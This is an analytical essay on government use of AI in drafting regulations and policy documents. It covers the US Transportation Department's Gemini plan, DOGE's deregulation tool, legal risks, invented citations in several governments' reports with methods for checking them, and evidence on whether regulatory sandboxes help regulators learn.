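In December 2025, the US Transportation Department demonstrated how AI could draft regulations to more than 100 employees, including senior lawyers and division heads. ProPublica reported on the event in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation, and staff could do the rest. He asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords into Gemini, which returned a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the text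 for the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule itself.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department didn't even need a very good rule. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." He wanted a rule to go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. White House review, public comment and the final rule would still follow.

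Good enough is a sensible standard for some rules, such as one that only replaces the name of an abolished office, but the department also writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines. Staff told ProPublica that this work takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The presenter seemed unworried that Gemini might invent facts, because staff would correct the drafts. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread a machine's work. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check drafts.

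ProPublica's account relies on anonymous employees and meeting notes, and the department did not respond to its questions. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rulemaking, but two administration technology officials doubted this, and one called it marketing. But an employee briefed on the matter said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it had not yet published.

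Stephen Lee reported in Bloomberg Law on 13 August 2026 that the department was using AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, to sort public comments and detect their sentiment. Former federal officials warned him that courts might overturn actions associated with AI. According to the Environmental Protection Network, he interviewed Betsy Southerland, a former science director in the EPA's water office.

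### Two plans from 2025

The Transportation Department wanted AI to write new rules, whereas DOGE had wanted it mainly to remove old ones. DOGE's tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and select roughly half for elimination by January 2026, according to a July 2025 Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was an early testing ground. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) consists of the slides and instructions that DOGE gave to staff there, which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through records requests. For each section of a regulation, the SweetREX software fetched the statutes that the regulation named as its authority and gave them to the model, with prompts of more than 8,000 words. It produced a spreadsheet with a row for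 each section and a yes or no on whether a statute required it. Staff could agree, disagree or exclude the section. The software would then draft the repeal. After the comment period, it would group the comments by argument, let staff choose which arguments belonged in the final rule, and email them a draft within minutes.

Whether a statute requires a rule is a poor test of whether to repeal the rule, because Congress often lets agencies make rules that it doesn't require. If a law tells HUD to keep subsidised housing safe but doesn't mention window guards, a rule on them could be lawful and useful, but the tool might mark it for deletion.

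The instructions also made deleting a section easier than keeping it, with elimination as "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the tool would delete, but only one to delete a section that it would keep. An official short of time would have had good reason to click "agree". Some of the tool's criteria were policy judgments, such as whether a rule placed undue burdens on business.

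*FAR from the APA*, a Notice & Comment post, reports that a third-year economics undergraduate created the tool, which ran mainly on Gemini. It also says the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reportedly used the tool to write all its deregulatory rules. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that officials also planned to use it to write new federal statutes.

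In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a broader plan, a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The office's system would link federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, and track the laws' effects. It would keep suggesting amendments as conditions changed, whereas DOGE had set a single target for repeals. The Emirates' federal assembly is mainly advisory, so fewer people can hold up a draft there than in the United States. Faster drafting would therefore probably shorten the whole process more, but fewer people could stop a bad law.

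### Promised and measured savings

The Emirati government forecast that AI would speed up lawmaking by 70%. This could mean that the process would take 70% less time, making it more than three times as fast. It could also mean that the government would produce 70% more laws in the same time, so each law would take 59% as long as before.

DOGE promised that its AI tool would cut the staff hours for each regulatory section by 93%. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports 36 hours without the tool and 2.4 with it, and applies these figures to the review of more than 100,000 comments. But that reduction is also 93%, so the figures may be totals for all the steps, not just comment review. DOGE's slides give no source for them.

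A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the baseline was "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks even for rules the department wanted out quickly. A baseline that is too low would understate the tool's saving, so the 2.4 hours are the more doubtful number. Officials using Britain's Consult tool took about 20 seconds to check the labels on one response. At that speed, checking 100,000 comments would take about 560 hours.

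Checking could reduce the saving without eliminating it. If the 36-hour figure is right and a lawyer spends an extra eight hours checking the tool's work on each section, the total rises from 2.4 hours to 10.4, and the saving falls from 93% to 71%. Staff would still get through the work about 3.5 times as fast, but drafts would wait just as long for comments or approval.

HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which is the closest thing to a measured result. An employee said the tool had misread the law. Marking these sections in a spreadsheet didn't by itself repeal anything, although The Daily Beast described them as regulations already stripped away. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop it was unclear whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule because of the tool. For comparison,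 the White House's record plan of July 2026 contained 702 deregulatory actions. One action can remove many sections, but the total is far from the 100,000 rules that DOGE hoped to eliminate.

An agency could measure how much time AI saves in drafting by giving two teams the same policy decision and the same evidence, and having only one of them draft the rule with a model. A lawyer who didn't know which team had used the model would send each draft back until it was good enough to publish. The agency would then compare the total hours spent on each draft, including the lawyer's.

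### Reasons written after the choice

The leading case on when missing or unsound reasons make a rule "arbitrary" or "capricious" is from 1983. The Supreme Court found that the Transportation Department had not adequately explained why it repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. An agency therefore needs good reasons to remove a rule as well as to make one. It also can't rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, which it risks doing if it uses a tool that scores rules by their burden on business.

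Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and the agency's lawyers can't supply better ones later. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) supports using AI to find duplicated or outdated rules but warns about this problem. Judges who published opinions with apparent AI errors could withdraw and correct them, but an agency could lose a whole rule over a mistake that would have been easy to fix.

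If officials choose a rule and then ask a model for the best justification, the rule's preamble may be persuasive without containing the reasons they acted on. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, say an agency that simply approves a model's choice risks having its reasons found "contrived". The Supreme Court used that word in 2019 when it rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.

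Officials were justifying decisions after the fact before they had AI. According to a post on Notice & Comment, agencies often essentially finish a rule before they take comments, then use the final version to protect the rule from lawsuits. Contractors frequently read and summarise the comments. AI lets agencies do all this faster and on a larger scale. An agency can let someone else polish its explanation, but it is vulnerable to legal challenge if the explanation is not its own or if nobody seriously considered the objections.

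Ascher and Lewis find further duties in past cases, which require agencies that base a rule on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its methods. By analogy, an agency using a language model would have to explain how it chose, prompted and tested the model. The analogy is strong when the model picks rules to repeal or summarises comments, because the agency then relies on the model's findings, but weaker when the model only rewords reasons an official has already supplied.

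A federal appeals court has also said that officials may breach their duty to consider comments if they rely on "severely skewed" staff summaries. Ascher and Lewis calculate that DOGE's plan allowed about 0.01 seconds of review per comment. An official with an "unalterably closed mind" can be disqualified from deciding a matter, and Ascher and Lewis suggest that a model prompted to defend one result might fit that description. They know of no challenger who has met this standard against a human official, so errors in the rule itself are probably a bigger risk for agencies.

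These arguments are strongest against an agency that barely reviews the model's work, and Ascher and Lewis accept that few agencies may review it so little. They quote DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that lawyers and policy experts still have substantial work to do after AI has done all it can.

*FAR from the APA* argues that the way agencies buy AI conflicts with these duties. Agencies usually buy software on ordinary commercial terms, which give them little power to make a supplier disclose its training data. The post recommends negotiated contracts, even though they take longer. But a judge could rarely learn from training data alone why a particular rule came out as it did. The agency's own prompts and drafts would be better evidence, and the agency can keep them unless its contract forbids it.

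### Finding out which rules AI drafted

A challenger who wants to argue that an agency left its decision to a model must first know that the agency used one. This is hard to establish because agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings and readers can't reliably recognise AI-written text, according to the abstract of a forthcoming paper by Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Dooling adds that courts presume officials have done their jobs properly unless somebody produces evidence to the contrary.

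The public has never known exactly who writes a rule, since staff, contractors and outside interests can all contribute. Dooling says this may have been acceptable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing. She thinks contractors have weakened that assumption and AI has completely undermined it. She accepts that outsiders and AI can legitimately help with rulemaking, but says people should make the policy decisions.

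The gap mostly protects rules that look sound but that no official thought through. A court can still strike down a rule whose preamble contradicts the evidence, no matter who wrote the rule. In his critique of the Transportation Department's plan, Ascher advises opponents to search new rules for such errors.

So far, outsiders have learned about AI drafting mainly from leaks and records requests, which are slow and incomplete. The law firm Mintz (2025) described a complaint accusing agencies of failing to answer such requests. Even the slides HUD released include pages on prompting labeled "Exemption 5", which allows agencies to withhold internal deliberations.

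Ascher wants people to press the Transportation Department, in court and in public comments, to disclose whether it used AI on a particular rule. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, cites advice from ACUS that being open about AI can help outsiders review an agency's decisions and accept its systems. The agency should name the model and say whether staff used it to search for evidence, summarise comments, suggest options or write the preamble. If every rule carried only the sentence "staff used AI", readers couldn't tell whether the AI had checked the spelling or chosen the policy.

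### Tasks that suit a model

Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, published by the Harvard Journal on Legislation, compares a language model to a capable junior employee. The model can review policy and legal literature, explain concepts, set out competing views, argue against a proposal and improve the prose. It is less reliable on specific factual questions unless staff give it the relevant documents.

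Managers review junior employees' work, and Ascher wants agencies to assign more senior reviewers to tasks where a mistake could do more harm. He also wants agencies to limit how much text a model produces to what staff can properly review. The Transportation Department's plan would do the opposite if it sent more drafts to fewer experts.

A model's answers are partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Ascher therefore suggests asking a question more than once, or with slightly different instructions. Differences between the answers are a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. During a long conversation, a model can also start to treat something the user suggested as an established fact. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts so they can spot when a user has steered the model.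 For example, a lawyer who sees that the prompt for a legal analysis was "explain why this rule is unlawful" knows to be suspicious of the analysis.

Officials often discover while writing that two parts of a policy conflict or that the evidence doesn't support a number, and they can miss these problems if a model writes the prose. Ascher quotes Dooling's warning: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An agency can keep some of the benefit of writing by having officials write the reasons for a policy themselves before a model expands them.

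### A drafting procedure

An agency could put these points into practice as follows, here for a rule that makes companies report serious AI failures.

1. Officials decide what to propose before they ask for a draft. They might choose a deadline of 72 hours over one of 24. A model can help them find options and objections, but they make the choice, and they stay willing to change it after reading the comments.

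2. The official responsible records the reasons in a short memo, without a model's help. It covers the legal authority, the evidence, the rejected options and the best argument against the choice. If the official can't explain why 72 hours is better than 24, the agency isn't ready to draft.

3. Staff give the model the memo, the statute and a numbered set of evidence. They tell it to cite one of these sources for every factual claim and to mark any gap instead of filling it. Somebody then opens each source to confirm that it supports the claim.

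4. The agency logs the model's version, the prompts, the documents supplied, the outputs and the edits. A reviewer can then see whether a reason came from the official's memo or first appeared in the model's draft. A new reason may be a good one, but it goes back to the officials, who decide whether they accept it.

5. A named subject expert and a lawyer sign the draft after checking that it gives the agency's actual reasons and that the regulatory text does what the preamble describes. DOGE's plan allowed a person 12 minutes to review a proposed repeal, according to Ascher and Lewis. The agency should instead ask its experts how long a proper review takes, and start only as many drafts as they have time to read.

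## Checking AI-assisted reports for invented citations and errors

On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. It proposed a national AI commission and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft because its reference list included articles that did not exist. According to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, no government had previously formally withdrawn an official document over AI errors of this kind.

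An invented citation refers to a source that does not exist, or that does not contain what is attributed to it. The South African draft had 67 references, and at least six were to non-existent articles in real journals. The journals' editors confirmed the articles were fake (ABP Live, *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*). Article One, a civil rights group, wrote to Malatsi about the draft on 24 April, and News24 reported the invented references the next day (Moonstone, *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*). The Cabinet had approved the draft on 25 March (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), so the references had got past the drafters, the department's reviewers and the ministers. Malatsi has since admitted that they didn't examine the bibliography (Whitehead, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, 2026).

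Two suspended officials later acknowledged that ChatGPT had helped to edit the document. Nobody had disclosed this during drafting. The department's director-general traced the references to a Chilean document that staff had translated from Spanish, but she did not say that the invented ones came from it. If they came from there, staff copied them without looking up the sources, as people did long before AI.

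The mistake has delayed the policy by far more time than a check would have taken. Looking up 67 references at five minutes each takes less than six hours. An unpaid panel of seven experts is now reviewing the draft and authenticating every reference, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset* (2026). The department first planned to publish a new version in January 2027. By September, Malatsi was promising only to put one before the Cabinet by the end of March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. South Africa will therefore have lost about a year, although some of that time is going into improving the policy.

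News24 soon found a worse list in a revised white paper on citizenship and immigration, which the Cabinet had also approved. Of the list's 148 references, 102 were faulty, according to Mokwena (2026) in *A for artificial*. Some titles were fictitious, some reports were untraceable, and some real works had the wrong authors or dates. The Department of Home Affairs suspended two officials and withdrew the list but kept the white paper. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department explained that somebody seemed to have generated the list after the text was written, because the text never cites it. The department therefore considers the policy unaffected, which is probably right, but only because the white paper never used the list as evidence.

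### Other governments' reports

In May 2025, the Trump administration published a report on children's health under the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". It cited studies that don't exist and gave the wrong authors and journals for others. The Washington Post found that some links contained "oaicite", a marker that often comes from ChatGPT. The marker is good evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find sources, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. White House Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt called the errors "formatting issues", and the administration posted a revised version a few hours later, which was hardly enough time to reconsider the conclusions that the original references supported.

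The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that AI had invented sources in two of its 2025 threat reports. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule in Germany found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were wrong, according to iAfrica, citing Der Spiegel.

A case at Education Scotland, the national agency for school improvement, was slower and more disputed. In April 2026, Brodie Runciman of the University of Edinburgh alerted officials to about 20 apparently invented references in papers for a school curriculum reform, according to Head Topics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error*. The government passed his complaint back to the agency, and the errors became public only when the press reported them months later. Education Scotland corrected the papers and said that it had used AI only for editing and that this had not caused the errors. Runciman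 thinks AI probably wrote some of the original content.

South African officials also described their use of ChatGPT as editing, but even editing can introduce errors. A model asked to tidy an incomplete reference may fill in a missing author or date with a plausible one, and someone who sees the task as formatting has little reason to check the facts again. Staff can catch such changes by comparing the reference list before and after any AI edit.

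### Reports by consultants

Australia's employment department hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic, noticed that the final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited a Sydney University law professor with a book he had never heard of and that seemed to be outside her field. "It was either hallucinated by AI or the world's best-kept secret," he said, according to Newser's *Australia Paid Deloitte $290K for a Report. There's an AI Issue*. He found up to 20 errors, and the report also included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

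In August, the Australian Financial Review began asking about the errors, and the department (DEWR) demanded a response from Deloitte by the end of the same day. The corrected report appeared on 3 October with more than a dozen errors removed, according to Region. People Matters reported that a new appendix disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that DEWR had licensed. In an apology letter, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

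Deloitte maintained that the errors had not affected its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for findings from its inspection of the system's code, which the Department of Finance described as part of the job, but less plausible for any legal point that relied on the invented quotation. To settle the matter, someone, preferably from outside Deloitte, would have to trace each finding back to its evidence.

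The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, in Canada, had two such reports in 2025: the Education Accord, a plan for its schools, and a 526-page Deloitte report on health care. The health report cited several non-existent studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). The Independent, a news outlet, exposed the false citations in November, and Deloitte reissued the report with corrected ones. Paoli treats the use of AI as an allegation, whereas iAfrica reports it as a fact.

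In 2025, KPMG, another large consultancy, published a paper on the benefits of AI. According to *A report on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026), an investigation found only in June 2026 that the paper was full of invented material.

In nearly all these cases, outsiders exposed the errors. They were usually academics or journalists who happened to know the subject or decided to look. An institution can't count on having such readers, especially for a dull report on a specialised subject.

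### Why models invent references

A language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. A famous paper's title and authors probably appear many times in the training data, so the most likely words are also the correct ones. The training data contains less about obscure subjects, so the model may combine an author who works in the field with a suitable journal and a title that fits the sentence, producing a reference that looks exactly like a correct one.

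Invented references easily fool readers because a well-formatted reference used to be a sign that somebody had at least seen the source. AI makes polished references easy to produce, just as it does polished public comments. A reviewer who recognises the name of a journal or researcher may not check further, especially given automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

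Ascher's comparison of a model to a junior employee is less helpful here, because a manager reviewing a junior's report rarely wonders whether the junior has cited a book that doesn't exist.

Connecting a model to a search engine should reduce invented citations, because the model can copy references from the pages it finds. But it can still misread a page, or find one that repeats an invented reference. Guardian Australia found that a submission to a parliamentary inquiry on domestic violence and suicide cited an apparently invented paper attributed to Divna Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Queensland. When Haslam looked into it, one of Google's AI services treated the paper as real and summarised its contents, according to Shorouk News. Searching for a reference is therefore a less reliable check than it used to be, because a false one may now return a convincing summary instead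 of nothing.

### How often it happens

The exposed cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted reports governments published in the same period, and journalists are more likely to examine a controversial report than a routine one. The cases also overrepresent the errors that are easiest to prove, since a citation to a nonexistent article makes a better news story than a misunderstanding of a real one.

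The South African Home Affairs department may produce better evidence. It has hired a law firm to review every policy document it has issued since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the firm publishes how many documents it checked and how many had faults, readers could calculate the share of documents with faults, though for only one department.

The broadest figures come from academic publishing. More than 2.5% of papers published in 2025 contained at least one citation that AI may have invented, up from 0.3% in 2024, according to ABP Live's account of an analysis in Nature. Ordinary carelessness can't easily explain such a steep rise. But 2.5% is the share of papers affected. If papers average 40 references and each affected paper has one invented reference, only about one reference in 1,600 is invented. That rate also covers papers written without AI, so it is a poor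 guide to how often a model invents a reference when asked for one.

The rate of invented citations depends on the model, the subject, and whether the model can search, so an agency should measure it on its own work. It could ask the model for references on questions its staff know well, once with search and once without, and look up every reference. The test has to be fairly large. If staff check 100 references and find two invented ones, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. If they find none, it could still be about 3%, which would mean about nine invented references in a report with 300. Staff should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

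People also copy references from other papers without reading the cited works, get dates wrong and overstate results. The coverage of these cases contains mistakes too. AllAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) described all 102 faulty references in the immigration paper as "completely fake", although some were real works with the wrong details. iAfrica reported that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of the $440,000 it had charged Australia, but $290,000 seems to be the value of the whole contract in US dollars. A fair test would therefore compare AI-assisted reports with reports that staff wrote without AI, and count misused sources as well as invented ones. People probably invent sources much less often than they misuse them, since a person who wants to cite a paper usually starts from one that exists.

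### Four checks, in order

Before checking what a source says, staff should confirm that it exists by matching its title, authors, publication and year together. The invented South African citations would have passed a check of the journal names alone, and those in the Newfoundland health report would have passed a check of the researchers' names.

A random sample is not enough for this. Suppose 6 of a report's 300 references are invented and a reviewer looks up 30 of them. The chance of missing all six is

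(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) × (267/297) × (266/296) × (265/295) ≈ 0.53

so the reviewer finds at least one only about 47% of the time. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to look up 117 references, and even then might find one invention and miss the rest. It is simpler to check all 300. By contrast, in the South African immigration paper, where 102 of 148 references were faulty, checking just three at random would have revealed a problem 97% of the time. Evidently nobody looked up even a handful.

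Software can do much of the checking. Guardian Australia wrote a program that extracted the references from submissions to parliamentary inquiries and compared them with academic databases. Journalists then examined the submissions with a high share of unmatched references and identified at least 39 that seemed to contain invented references. This method would tend to miss a submission with one invented reference among 50 real ones. Academic databases also leave out many government reports, court judgments and older books, so an unmatched reference isn't necessarily invented. If a database covers 85% of the real references in the 300-reference example, the software flags the six invented references and about 44 real ones, leaving about 50 to check by hand instead of 300.

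The program should compare references with a database, not ask a language model whether they look right, because a model can summarize a paper that doesn't exist, as Google's did with the Haslam paper. The markers that ChatGPT leaves in web links are a useful warning, and more than 100 of the Australian submissions had them. But a marked link may lead to a good source, and anybody can delete the marker.

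If an agency uses AI to summarise public comments, an invented study in one comment can end up in the agency's own analysis. Staff therefore need to check the sources behind any outside claim they rely on, even if they didn't ask a model to find it.

Next, somebody has to open the source and find the claim. An institute based at Sydney University was seeking $20 million for gambling education. Its review cited a Productivity Commission inquiry for the claim that every dollar spent on prevention in schools returns $8 to $10. The claim isn't in the inquiry, according to Guardian Australia's *Concerns Over 'AI Slop' Used by Sydney University-Based Institute*. Searching a database for the reference wouldn't have caught the error, because the inquiry exists. The review also had at least 21 references with broken links, missing papers, or links to the wrong papers. Its defenders blamed a reference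 "editing tool" and said the claims were sound.

For background claims, checking a sample may be enough at this stage, since misstatements are likely to be more common than inventions. If 24 of 240 background references misstate their source, a random sample of 40 has about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewers who find several should check the rest. For main findings and figures that the policy depends on, reviewers should check every source.

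A report can also cite a source accurately and still draw a conclusion the source doesn't support. If the Productivity Commission had written that prevention in schools pays for itself, officials would still have needed to ask whether the finding applied to gambling, and to the programme that wanted the money. This check needs someone who knows the subject. It should include simple comparisons with known totals, which can catch errors in claims that have no citation. One of the Scottish papers stated that more than 200,000 pupils had studied Higher physical education, when fewer than 150,000 pupils had taken exams across all subjects that summer.

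The hardest errors to find are omissions. For example, a report that recommends making companies disclose AI failures within 24 hours might accurately cite three studies of industries where fast reporting prevented accidents, but leave out two studies of industries where companies overwhelmed the regulator with trivial reports. It would pass every check described so far. To find the gap, an expert who hasn't seen the reference list could list the most important studies on the subject, including those that weigh against the recommendation, and then compare the two lists. No list is complete, so omissions matter only if they would change the recommendation.

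### How much of the saved time checking takes

Suppose staff take 200 hours to research and write a 300-reference report without AI and 40 hours with it, a saving of 160 hours before any checking. The figures here are invented, but an agency could replace them with its own.

| Check | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Database search, then 5 minutes on each of 50 unmatched references | 4 |
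| It says what the report claims | 10 minutes on each of 300 references | 50 |
| It supports the conclusion | 30 minutes on each of 20 main claims | 10 |
| The omissions are acceptable | Separate search by an expert | 16 |

Checking takes 80 hours in total, half the time AI saved. Almost two-thirds of those hours are spent reading sources to confirm what they say. Someone writing a report without AI does most of that reading along the way, so AI did not fully save this time. If staff read only the 60 sources behind the main findings and a random 40 of the others, the total falls to about 47 hours, or 29% of the time saved.

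The existence check takes only about 3% of the time saved, so an agency has no good reason to skip it. The time needed for the other three checks varies far more with the subject. A legal analysis with 30 long judgments could take longer to check than a survey of 300 short articles. An agency short of time can ask the model for fewer references, which makes each one easier to check and the report easier to read.

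### Disclosure, refunds and contracts

After its draft policy collapsed, South Africa's communications department imposed rules on staff use of AI. Director-General Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani told Parliament that the government could not rely on people to say when they had used AI, and wanted stronger ways to verify their work. She was right to want verification as well as disclosure. Disclosure tells a reviewer where to look harder, but staff who fear punishment may hide their use of AI. Checking references helps even then, because a checked reference is equally reliable whether a person or an AI found it. The department says it doesn't treat AI use as misconduct in itself, which should make staff more likely to disclose it.

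Contracts with consultants can set similar rules. iAfrica reported that the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning", and can assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Disclosure would help officials plan their checks, but a bidder that discloses its plans fully can still deliver false references.

Large enough refunds give consultants a reason to check their reports. Deloitte returned about US$60,000 (CFO Dive) of its US$290,000 Australian fee (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*), or about a fifth. Deborah O'Neill, a senator in Australia's governing Labor party, called the refund a "partial apology". At an assumed US$150 an hour, the 80 hours of checking in the example above would cost US$12,000. A firm that cared only about a US$60,000 refund would find the checks worthwhile only if it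 expected to be caught without them at least one time in five. A firm like Deloitte would lose more from a damaged reputation than from the refund, but smaller contractors whose reports nobody reads have less to fear.

A better contract could require the consultant to supply a copy of every source with the relevant passage marked, along with the prompts and outputs from any AI tool, so that the agency could easily find errors before paying. The agency would check that every source exists, read the important ones, and withhold the final payment until the report passed. The consultant would correct any errors at its own expense and show in writing which findings had depended on them. DEWR could have asked for the prompts and outputs, since the model ran under its licence.

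## Whether regulatory sandboxes shorten regulators' learning time

Officials often have to write rules for products that hardly anyone has used, and even a report with accurate citations can only describe what people already know. A regulatory sandbox lets officials watch a product in limited use before they write the rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first one in 2015, for financial technology. By 2021, there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

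A sandbox can help firms raise money and enter a market. It can make consumers safer, or expose them to a product that the ordinary rules would have kept from them. The regulator can also learn something from it that leads to a better general rule, and only this effect would help with the pacing problem. A sandbox can succeed at one of these and fail at the others, so the amount of money firms raised is weak evidence of how much the regulator learned.

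### From application to exit

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, need the regulator's help, and have a test plan and safeguards for its customers (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*). An FCA case officer helped each firm design its test and complete its paperwork. The firm then offered its product to a limited set of customers under a restricted licence and reported regularly on the results. After six months it submitted a final report and left, often applying for a full licence.

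Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, has an eight-step procedure for AI in health care. A company submits a proposal of 2 to 10 pages, then one of 20 to 50 pages or more, which outside experts review. Officials try to make the product fail before they sign an agreement, according to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The agreement may exempt the company from a rule, cap its fines, or give it time to fix a violation before it faces a penalty. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) also provides for agreements that clarify how a law applies to a product.

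During the test, the company sends the office data every month and meets officials to discuss it. By the end of the eleventh month, it submits an annual report, in which it can ask for an extension or a change in the law. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice, for a maximum of three years.

Sandboxes often don't lead to a decision about the general rule. Utah's office can't rewrite a rule itself, and when an agreement ends, the old rule applies to the company again. The office must report its findings and any recommended legislation to a legislative committee each year, so the lessons can reach people able to act on them. But the law sets no deadline for deciding whether to change the rule the company wanted relaxed.

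European governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes on 4 December 2026. The principles include guidance on collecting and analysing results and an exit strategy for bringing the tested product to market, and they encourage governments to agree on how to evaluate sandboxes (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Agreeing on evaluation would be useful, but a plan for what happens to the rule after the test would matter more to firms that never took part.

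### What the financial studies measured

Cornelli and colleagues studied how much money British financial technology firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA admitted 118 firms to its sandbox in five cohorts, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later. Since the FCA chose both groups, this partly accounts for the possibility that admitted firms may be better than others. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, or roughly $700,000, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The increase in capital was almost the same when the researchers compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered.

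The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and was no longer statistically significant after four. Because a test takes six months, investors seem to have responded mainly to the firm's admission rather than to the final test results. Cornelli and colleagues likewise interpret admission as a certificate of quality. They also found that firms benefited less if their chief executive had a background in financial law, which suggests that the case officers' advice also helped. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to file patents.

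Hellmann and colleagues were less convinced that the sandbox itself helped the firms in it. They matched each admitted start-up to another high-growth start-up from the same industry and founding year, then estimated a model that in simplified form is

outcome = *β* × (ever admitted) + *γ* × (after entry) + controls

*β* measures how admitted companies differed from the others, and *γ* measures whether they did better after entry than before. Admitted companies had an average of 22 employees, compared with 11 for the others, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. But Hellmann and colleagues found no significant change in size or fundraising after entry, and concluded that the sandbox mostly selected better companies.

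Their fundraising comparison had only 38 admitted companies, so it could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one as large as Cornelli and colleagues found. It estimated *γ* as a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of raising money in a quarter, and the published statistics imply a margin of error of about 7 points. Admitted companies had raised money in about 20% of quarters before entry, so a 50% increase would have been about 10 points. Hellmann and colleagues think part of the disagreement comes from Cornelli and colleagues' model, which let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics.

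Hellmann and colleagues found a benefit for companies outside the sandbox. After a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. One possible reason is that a regulator's decision about one firm guides later firms. In their example, the FCA agreed that a crowdfunding platform's investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later founders could expect it to accept the same arrangement.

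This is the closest either study comes to showing that a regulator's learning reached other firms. But founders may also have followed investors into a fashionable industry. The researchers tested nine time lags for each outcome, which makes it more likely that some results are due to chance.

Comparing countries with and without sandboxes would avoid the problem that regulators choose which firms enter them. In a master's thesis, Ojeda Plasencia (2023) made this comparison for financial technology funding across the European Economic Area from 2013 to 2021 and found no significant effect of sandboxes. This study also measured funding, not how quickly regulators learn. Cornelli and colleagues said in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers, and neither they nor Hellmann and colleagues measured whether the FCA changed its rules sooner.

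### What Utah has learned

Utah publishes its agreements, so outsiders can follow some of what its officials learn. According to National Law Review, the state's first agreements were with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health app for teenagers, Dentacor, which helps diagnose dental conditions, and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions. At least four more companies have since joined: Legion Health and August AI with prescription services, Nolla Health with acne treatment, and Expect Fitness with physical therapy. Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

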